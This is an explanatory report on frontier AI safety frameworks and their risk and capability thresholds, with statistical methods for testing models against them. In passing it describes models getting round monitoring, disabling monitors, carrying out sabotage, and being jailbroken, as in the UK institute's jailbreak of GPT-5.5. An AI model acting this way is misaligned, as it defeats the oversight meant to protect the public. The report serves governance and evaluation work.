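Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. It is also the least closely tied to harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that better algorithms can produce dangerous models with less compute than expected. A compute threshold can therefore miss small dangerous models. It can also flag more large, harmless models than evaluators can handle. Koessler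 and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look. The EU's AI Act uses its threshold of 10^25 operations in roughly the same way.

Capabilities are a better proxy for risk and are still fairly easy to test. But the same capability can carry very different risks depending on who can access the model and how well prepared society is. Koessler and colleagues write that companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely it is to. They note that this can make the thresholds too strict. For example, a capability might look alarming even though hardly any criminals could access the model.

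Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds risk models to work out which capabilities would exceed that level without extra safeguards. These become the capability thresholds, which the company mainly relies on to make decisions about particular models. The worked example followed this route from a 1% tolerance to a value of p, and then to a test score.

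One advantage of this approach is consistency. If a company sets its cyber and biology thresholds separately, it may accidentally accept ten times as much risk in one domain as in the other. The company also commits itself in advance. After months of work on a model, staff have strong reasons to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable, and a number written down beforehand makes that harder. A regulator can also set a risk threshold without specifying any safeguards, so companies can adopt better ones as they are invented.

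### Are the estimates good enough?

The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues largely accept, is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and rare catastrophes are hard to predict in any field. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. The Frontier Model Forum adds that AI may fail in unprecedented ways. It regards capability thresholds as a good compromise for now, because companies can use them while risk estimates remain uncertain.

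Bad estimates can also do harm because they look scientific. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the results they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". Suppose a company's filter blocks 90% of attempts and p could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. The company could make its 1% tolerance appear safe just by choosing the lowest value.

Defenders of risk estimates reply that capability thresholds depend on them too, whether or not a company writes down a number. Murray and colleagues argue that unless someone measures the risk, nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or justify calling them sufficient. This is a good reason to estimate risk, but it doesn't show that the estimates are trustworthy.

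Koessler and colleagues propose that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. If estimated risk exceeds the threshold, for instance, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could also keep a capability threshold that an estimate suggests is too lax, if the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it weakens the advantage of committing in advance, because a company could dismiss inconvenient estimates as unreliable.

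Some conclusions hold even when the numbers are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimated that, for a model about as capable as Mythos Preview, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the extra damage from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. For a limit of $500 million, it would have to fall to 0.74%. The 1.5% figure is comparable to blocking 98.5% of harmful use in the worked example, and it implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of damage a year.

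These figures depend on an uncertain estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. At the low end of the estimate's range, $100 billion, public access would add about $13 billion, and exposure would have to fall to 7.5%. At the high end, $1 trillion, exposure would have to fall to 0.75%. Public access exceeds the $1 billion limit in every case, but whether access for vetted customers would stay under it depends on the numbers chosen. The other inputs are the paper's own illustrative guesses, which nobody has verified, so even the conclusion about public access is provisional. Still, the example suggests that ruling out a release may require less precise estimates than approving one.

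### Safety margins

A company that doesn't trust its estimates can leave a safety margin by setting the KRI threshold lower than the risk model suggests or by requiring stronger safeguards.

Uncertainty alone is a reason for a margin, even if the best guess is right on average. Suppose the company in the worked example thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.05% or 5%. The midpoint on a multiplicative scale is 0.5%, which would require blocking 90% of attempts. But the average risk comes almost entirely from the 5% case, so the company would have to block about 98% of attempts to keep the average at 1%. The less a company knows about p, the stronger its safeguards should be.

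Test results also need a margin. Anterola and colleagues would trigger their lowest threshold when the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's completion rate is above zero. They intend this to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the threshold, but with the type of interval they use, one completion always raises the lower end above zero and so triggers it.

For safety, the more worrying mistake is to miss a capability the model has. A model that completes the attack 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. After ten failures, a cautious company would therefore use the upper end of the interval and assume that the success rate could be as high as about 26%. If 100 attempts all failed, the upper end would drop to about 3%.

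The company also needs time to build its safeguards. The best Cybench score rose from about 20% to 55% in roughly eight months of 2025. If level 3 security took eight months to put in place, a company with a 60% threshold would have had to start when its model scored about 20%. Campos and colleagues suggest forecasting capabilities before training, so the company knows which safeguards it will probably need.

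Margins have drawbacks because a stricter filter blocks more legitimate users, including people who defend computer networks, and a lower KRI threshold can delay a harmless model. Koessler and colleagues describe this as a choice between false alarms and missed dangers. A company or regulator that worries more about missed dangers should set stricter thresholds. How much more it should worry is a value judgement that better estimates won't settle.

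### Who should set the tolerance

In aviation, the regulator sets the risk tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to one in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues calculate is one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. They cite this as a model for AI, where they think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate choice. The people who would suffer from an AI-enabled attack are mostly not the company's customers or shareholders, so the company has no obvious right to decide how much risk they should bear.

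The aviation limit is useful partly because engineers have extensive data and understand how aircraft fail, so they can check designs against it. An AI regulator could set an equally precise limit, but for now nobody could show whether a model met it. The regulator would also have to choose a unit. Koessler and colleagues think a limit per year would fit the business cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

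Other industries offer little agreement on where to set the threshold. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference. Regulators can instead weigh costs against benefits, as the maritime industry has done using company revenue to measure benefit. This would be harder for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

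A regulator can set two limits instead of one. For the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Regimes with two limits typically require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. A similar rule for AI would give a company a reason to improve its safeguards even after it had met the minimum.

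Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want companies to state their own tolerances, consult the public about them, and justify any large departure from the norms in other industries. A tolerance has to specify both a level of harm and how likely that harm is allowed to be. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which specifies only the level of harm.

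Even if a regulator set the tolerance, the company would probably still estimate the risk, and it could meet a strict limit by producing a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using a range of outside assessors, and asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack so that none of them can easily sway the overall estimate. They also think the regulator may need to make its own estimates, which would require access to the company's test results and its data on how well the safeguards work.

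## The indicators and thresholds in published frameworks

Most frontier safety frameworks pair each threshold with the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level. Even companies concerned about the same harm disagree about where to set the threshold and which safeguards to require.

### OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026. It covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). To be tracked, a capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must also require frontier AI and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

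Each area has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could help novices create known threats. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved.

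In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful software flaws and ways to exploit them. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

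For self-improvement, the High threshold is a model that has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research.

At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls in all three areas. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. Only for cybersecurity does it require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. These safeguards must be in place before large-scale use inside OpenAI, since a model good at hacking might get around the company's own monitoring. A model that reached High only in self-improvement would need just the security controls, although OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible further step for any High model.

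In April 2025, OpenAI had no safeguards to list for Critical models. In all three areas, its stated response is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what these safeguards would be.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the safeguards the company now required. Code written by Astra has to run in stronger isolation, with more barriers between that code and the internet. Automated monitors check all use of Astra with tools, and staff are expected to pause the activity if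 they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this threshold as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the individual steps. That summary omits the framework's requirements that the exploits cover all severity levels and that the systems be critical. It therefore doesn't show by itself whether Astra met the full wording or a looser version.

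OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. In the meantime, it has added rules that depend on the stage a model has reached. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also now believes that frontier models should train without live internet access.

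### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. For each threshold, it lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to have regardless of what other companies do, and a more ambitious set that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow alone. Under the simpler May 2025 version, a model that crossed certain thresholds could go on sale only with a package of safeguards called ASL-3 in place, and only after a further check that ASL-3 was enough.

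Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could be less safe. The argument may be right, but after the change a reader can no longer look up a threshold and assume that Anthropic will do everything it thinks the threshold calls for.

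Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show the gap between its own plans and what it recommends for the industry. The first covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on conversations, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. The second threshold covers new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. For these models, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. But it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at level 4 of the five-level scale developed by RAND,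 a research organisation, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model.

Another threshold, for misaligned AI, depends on both a model's capabilities and how people use it. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model that is below the threshold as a chatbot could therefore cross it when used to help train its successor. Anthropic plans to respond mostly by reporting on the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the monitoring in place.

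The last threshold is for automated research, though for now Anthropic tests only for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of progress in one. In its example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain, so progress has doubled if one year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

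The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US financial regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated the day before and gave Anthropic's view that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card is about one model and the statement to the regulator is about the company's rate of progress.

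The difference could still affect the safeguards. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. It defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the automated research threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could meet the threshold as a company without any model that triggers the review.

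Other planned safeguards at this threshold include logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for problems. Anthropic also set itself the goal of having internal testers who are better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. This goal works like a key control indicator. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of it for chemical and biological filters as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with reward programmes run between April and September.

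### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels mark the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains both sets of changes.

Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this would reasonably lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a term from risk estimation, but the announcement gives no figure for "severe", so the company still has to judge whether an estimate is large enough.

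Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. In version 3.0 of its framework, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Such models could be dangerous before release because people might misuse them and the company would probably use them to develop other AI systems.

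In some areas, Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner. Watching a lower level gives a company more warning before its model reaches the upper one, which should help when safeguards take months to build.

### Meta

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's Frontier AI Framework. Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. It then describes threat scenarios that could lead to each, lists the capabilities a model would need, and tests for them. It argues that outcomes are a more stable basis for thresholds than capabilities, which change as the technology advances.

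The outcomes fall under cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. In one cyber scenario, AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find, and does so at much lower cost or in much less time. In another, AI runs large-scale scams by picking victims, winning their trust over long conversations and moving the money. Under loss of control, Meta looks for failures in its own means of control, such as new capabilities appearing faster than the company can evaluate them or a model disabling the systems that monitor it.

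The same three risk levels apply to all of these. A model is High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario, and Meta will release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate. A Moderate model has relevant capabilities but couldn't contribute substantially to any scenario, so Meta considers it safe for broad release without safeguards specific to these scenarios.

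Meta rates a model Critical if further development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario, for instance while the model is still in training, or if release could "uniquely enable" a scenario in a way that Meta can't mitigate. Meta describes its levels as measures of risk before mitigation, but the second condition depends on whether a mitigation exists, so a better safeguard could move a model from Critical to High without any change in the model.

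Taken literally, Meta's security requirements also leave more room for compromise on its most dangerous models, rated Critical, than on those one level down, rated High. Meta promises stronger controls to prevent theft and tampering for High models, but for Critical models it promises similar controls only as far as they are technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

### Six other companies

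The frameworks from xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, G42 and Naver are mostly shorter, and these descriptions apply to the editions current in late 2025.

xAI set numerical limits on how its finished system behaves. In its August 2025 framework, the system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. It should also lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The limit on restricted questions is closer to a KCI threshold than a KRI threshold, because it measures the system with its safeguards on.

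Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is "material uplift" beyond what other public research and tools provide. As public tools improve, a model has to offer more help to reach this threshold. OpenAI keeps its biology threshold from shifting in this way by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021.

Microsoft uses inexpensive benchmarks to identify models that need a fuller assessment, then rates those models from low to critical. NVIDIA scores a model partly on its intended use and how independently it acts, so one model can get different scores in different products. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, sets thresholds only for biology and cybersecurity and pairs them with graded levels of protection. Naver, a South Korean internet company, reassesses its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

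### The thresholds side by side

The table covers the main thresholds at the four companies with the most detailed frameworks, plus those of xAI and Amazon.

| Company and version | Risk domain | Threshold in short | Required or planned safeguard | Number or description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biology and chemistry | High: helps novices create known threats | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release | Description |
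| OpenAI, version 2 | Cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | As above, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Description |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Cybersecurity | Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Description |
| OpenAI, version 2 | AI self-improvement | High: like a skilled assistant for every researcher | Security controls | Description |
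| OpenAI, version 2 | AI self-improvement | Critical: a new model generation in one fifth of the 2024 time, or a superhuman research agent | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Number, or description |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic training | ASL-3 protections | Description |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | New chemical and biological weapons | Replaces a scarce world-leading specialist | At least ASL-3 strength, for more uses | Description |
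| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Misaligned AI | Could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage | Public reporting on capabilities, tendencies and monitoring | Description |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Automated AI research | Replaces all researchers, or doubles the rate of progress | Security research, logging, alignment tests, outside review | Number |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Harmful manipulation | Changes beliefs and behaviour, with severe expected harm | Safety case before release | Description |
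| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | AI research | Accelerates research to potentially destabilising levels | Safety case before release and, for advanced levels, large-scale internal use | Description |
| Meta, version 2 | All three domains | High: substantially contributes to a threat scenario | Safeguards that reduce risk to Moderate before release | Description |
| Meta, version 2 | All three domains | Critical: development contributes, or release uniquely enables | Safeguards before further development or release | Description |
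| xAI, August 2025 | Biology and chemistry | Answers 1 in 20 restricted questions or more | Better safeguards before release | Number |
| Amazon, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | Gives non-experts material uplift | Safeguards before release | Description |

### One fifth of the time

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is among the most precise in any framework, but it still leaves a lot to judgement. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research scientist (the leading indicator) or by causing "a generational model improvement" in one fifth of the calendar time that the same progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" (the lagging indicator).

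**A generational improvement** has no defined unit of measurement. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example, and suggests that one fifth of the normal time would be about four weeks, which implies a normal gap of about 20 weeks. That fits the full releases of the two models in December 2024 and April 2025, about 19 weeks apart. But OpenAI first showed them in September and December 2024, about 14 weeks apart, and one fifth of that is less than three weeks. To determine whether a generational improvement has occurred, OpenAI would need to choose in advance a set of tests on which the newest models still have room to improve, and say how many points make a generation.

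It is harder to establish that the model **caused** the improvement than to measure how fast the improvement was. Suppose progress is five times as fast as in 2024, but the company also has ten times as much computing power and twice as many researchers. The model may have caused only part of the speedup. The best evidence would come from giving similar research projects to teams with and without the model and comparing how long they take. This comparison would still miss some effects, because a team without the model benefits from tools that the model built.

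The "several months" requirement makes the indicator slow. If "several" means three, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The leading indicator is meant to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't say which scientists the agent has to beat, or at which tasks. A fair test would give the agent and leading researchers the same unpublished problems and have judges assess the results without knowing who produced them.

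A company can also meet one indicator without the other. OpenAI defines this threshold as fully automated research, but a company could meet the lagging indicator without full automation if AI helped its human researchers work five times faster.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up. On the scale in Anthropic's example, a doubling is an 81-fold gain in a year and a fivefold speed-up is about a 59,000-fold gain (9^5). A company that tripled its pace could therefore be over Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's lagging indicator. But crossing Anthropic's threshold has milder consequences, so it's hard to say which company is stricter overall. Anthropic's framework calls for a list of projects and reports, whereas OpenAI's calls for a halt until adequate safeguards are specified.

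### "Meaningful" help for novices

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could do without the model but with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

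Fixing the baseline year stops a company from arguing that its model adds nothing because rival models are just as dangerous. It also makes the comparison harder to run, because search engines now include AI, which the comparison group would have to do without. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon allows a later baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the same model could provide more uplift by OpenAI's standard than by Anthropic's.

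The wording "enables them to create" requires strong evidence. A written exam can show that a model knows the relevant biology, but not that a novice could follow its advice in a laboratory. The most direct evidence would come from a human uplift study, run as a randomised trial with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. One group of novices would use the model without its safeguards, and the other would use tools available in 2021.

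The trial would still not settle what counts as "meaningful". Suppose 5% of novices succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it. Under standard statistical assumptions, a trial needs about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the model raises success only to 8%, the trial needs more than 1,000 people per group. A company that runs a small trial and finds no significant effect may just have missed a modest one.

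A modest effect could also be serious. If ten groups of novices tried each year, an increase in their success rate from 5% to 8% would mean an average of 0.3 more successful attacks a year, or about one every three years. Most people would call that meaningful for an attack that could kill thousands. If only one group tried per century, the same increase would matter much less. The trial measures only the change in success rate, so the company also needs a risk model. The company should choose the smallest effect that counts as meaningful before it sees the results.

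Meta's "substantially contribute" and Amazon's "material uplift" have the same problem. Meta's "uniquely enable" is easier to interpret, because it depends on whether the scenario would be possible without the model. But it is a poor guide to risk on its own, because a model could make an already possible attack ten times as likely without uniquely enabling it.

### How the wording has changed

Several companies have removed numbers from their frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 draft used a twofold time saving on key cyber tasks to define Medium risk in cybersecurity, but the company later dropped that figure. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave "2x" as an example in its threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, and Version 3.0 omitted it. Flynn and colleagues write that the revision sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment,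 but they don't mention removing the figure. A company that measured a 2.1-fold acceleration would have had difficulty denying that it met the old wording, but it could argue either way under the new one. xAI's final framework also left out specific thresholds that had been in its draft.

OpenAI also reduced its number of levels, from Low, Medium, High and Critical in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to only High and Critical in version 2. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the aim as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the lower levels arguably did nothing, since OpenAI was willing to release Medium models anyway, but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were. Google DeepMind seems to have reached a similar view, since it added a lower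 level a year later.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a tracked risk because the company judged that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. thezvi found this unconvincing, citing the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own beliefs or interests. Five months later, Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold. OpenAI returned to the topic in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published to show how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the company now has two sets of risk categories.

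Anthropic has made its wording more precise in at least one place. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the rate of progress in version 3.1, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The two differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers, so overall progress speeds up by less.

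Anthropic also removed an easier threshold when it rewrote its policy. In March 2025, it had split its AI research threshold into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't reach this level, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later. Version 3.4 has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible. Its models may have been close to the old threshold when Anthropic replaced it with a harder one, but that doesn't show why the company made the change. Its published reasons for the rewrite concern competition between developers.

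### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic's experience with its first policy is the best argument for flexible wording. The policy named particular tests and deadlines, and after a year Anthropic reported several small departures from it. It had finished one round of tests three days late, using the time to improve them. It had replaced some placeholder tasks with others it considered better, without the formal amendment that one reading of the policy required. It also couldn't show that its tests left the safety margin the policy described, because nobody could predict capabilities that precisely. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance.

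Tests also go out of date, as Cybench did within about a year. A threshold that describes what an attacker could achieve lasts longer, and the company can change the test without changing the threshold. For this reason, Meta has no fixed set of evaluations. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and says that outside bodies should ultimately judge.

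The drawback is that the company that wants to release the model also interprets the threshold until such bodies exist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that version 2 isn't much of a commitment and raises moderate concern about its thresholds, especially those for cyber. A company could keep most of the benefits of flexibility by describing the capability in its framework and publishing the tests and passing scores for each model before testing begins. It could update the tests and scores for the next model, but not for the current one after seeing an inconvenient result.

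There is some renewed interest in numerical limits. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports his figures, which are logarithms of perplexity on OpenAI's own data: about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for models with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

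This indicator would be continuous and hard to saturate quickly, and a company could track it during training. It is only a proposal, and Pachocki lists several weaknesses himself. Developers use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and perplexity doesn't correspond to particular tasks. Letting a model reason step by step also makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. o1 and o3, the models in OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, both rely on that kind of reasoning, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss much of the progress that the self-improvement threshold is meant to catch.

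## Measuring a model and judging whether a threshold is reached

A threshold has no effect until somebody tests a model and decides whether the results meet it. That decision depends partly on when the company tests the model, which version it uses, how hard it tries to bring out the model's abilities, and how much evidence it requires, so two companies could test the same model against the same threshold and reach opposite findings.

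### When to test

A company can test by date, by the amount of computation that has gone into training, or before a decision such as a release. Naver, for example, reassesses every three months. Testing by date can catch a model that has become more dangerous without being retrained, because people have built better tools for it.

Testing a model each time its training compute grows by a set factor catches rapid gains during training, provided the factor is small enough. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks, and each doubling of its training compute adds 15 percentage points. If the threshold is 35%, the model reaches it after one doubling. A company that tests at every doubling would catch this, but one that tests only when compute has quadrupled would not notice until the model had trained for another doubling and scored 50%.

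Tests just before release examine the model that customers will get, but they miss any danger during training and can delay the release. To limit the delay, Campos and colleagues would do everything in advance except the measurements and open-ended red teaming, which would take place during training and before release. The time for testing can still be short. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to it, used five tasks, and called its evaluation preliminary.

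### Which version to test

A model changes during training, and its developer may produce several versions of the finished model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of its dangerous-capability tests for that model. Anthropic tested the final model, two partly trained snapshots, and a "helpful-only" version, which has less safety training and so refuses fewer requests.

Refusals can hide what a model can do. If a model refuses 80% of the questions on a test and answers the rest correctly, it scores 20%, but someone who found a way around the refusals might get nearly 100%. Testing a helpful-only version therefore measures capability better. To measure the safeguards, the company has to test the product with its filters and safety training in place.

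Outside evaluators may test a different version of a model from the one customers get. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak gets around a model's safeguards across requests, not just for one. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that the final configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test that configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

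OpenAI also sells GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with far more computing power for each answer. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi notes that OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it expects a difference that matters, and he thinks this is usually fine. Skipping the separate test is riskier when the ordinary version scores just below a threshold, because the extra computing power could push Pro over it.

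### How hard to try

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. Small differences in prompt wording can also change the result considerably.

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly affect its test result. A model that solves a task 2% of the time will almost certainly fail if it gets one try. With 50 independent tries, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the company should allow 50 tries depends on the attacker in its risk model. A criminal looking for a software flaw can run the model all night and keep whatever works. Someone trying to follow a laboratory procedure may have the materials for only a few attempts.

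### Ruling a threshold in and ruling it out

Suppose a company sets a threshold at a 10% success rate on a certain kind of task. It gives the model 20 independent tasks of that kind, and the model fails them all. A model with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20), so the company can't rule out that its model has reached the threshold.

The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, which here is the success rate p at which 20 straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

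(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The threshold of 10% is below this bound, so the test hasn't ruled it out. To rule it out, the company needs enough failures in a row that a model with a 10% success rate would produce them at most 5% of the time. That takes 29 failures, since 0.9^28 is 5.2% and 0.9^29 is 4.7%. Lower thresholds require much longer tests.

| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row needed |
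|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Ruling out a given success rate takes more tasks if the model solves one than if it solves none. With one success, the company needs 46 tasks in total to rule out a rate of 10%.

Showing that the model has reached the threshold requires a result that would be unlikely if its true success rate were below 10%. Five successes in 20 tasks would be enough, because a model with a 10% rate solves five or more only about 4% of the time. Four or fewer successes would be inconclusive, so no result on this 20-task test could show that the model is below the threshold.

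The company has to decide in advance what it will do when a test is inconclusive. If it adds safeguards only when a test shows that the model has reached the threshold, it benefits from running small, inconclusive tests. If it adds them unless a test rules the threshold out, it has a reason to test more. It should also fix the confidence level beforehand. At 80% confidence instead of 95%, the upper bound after 20 failures is about 8%, so the same result would rule out the 10% threshold.

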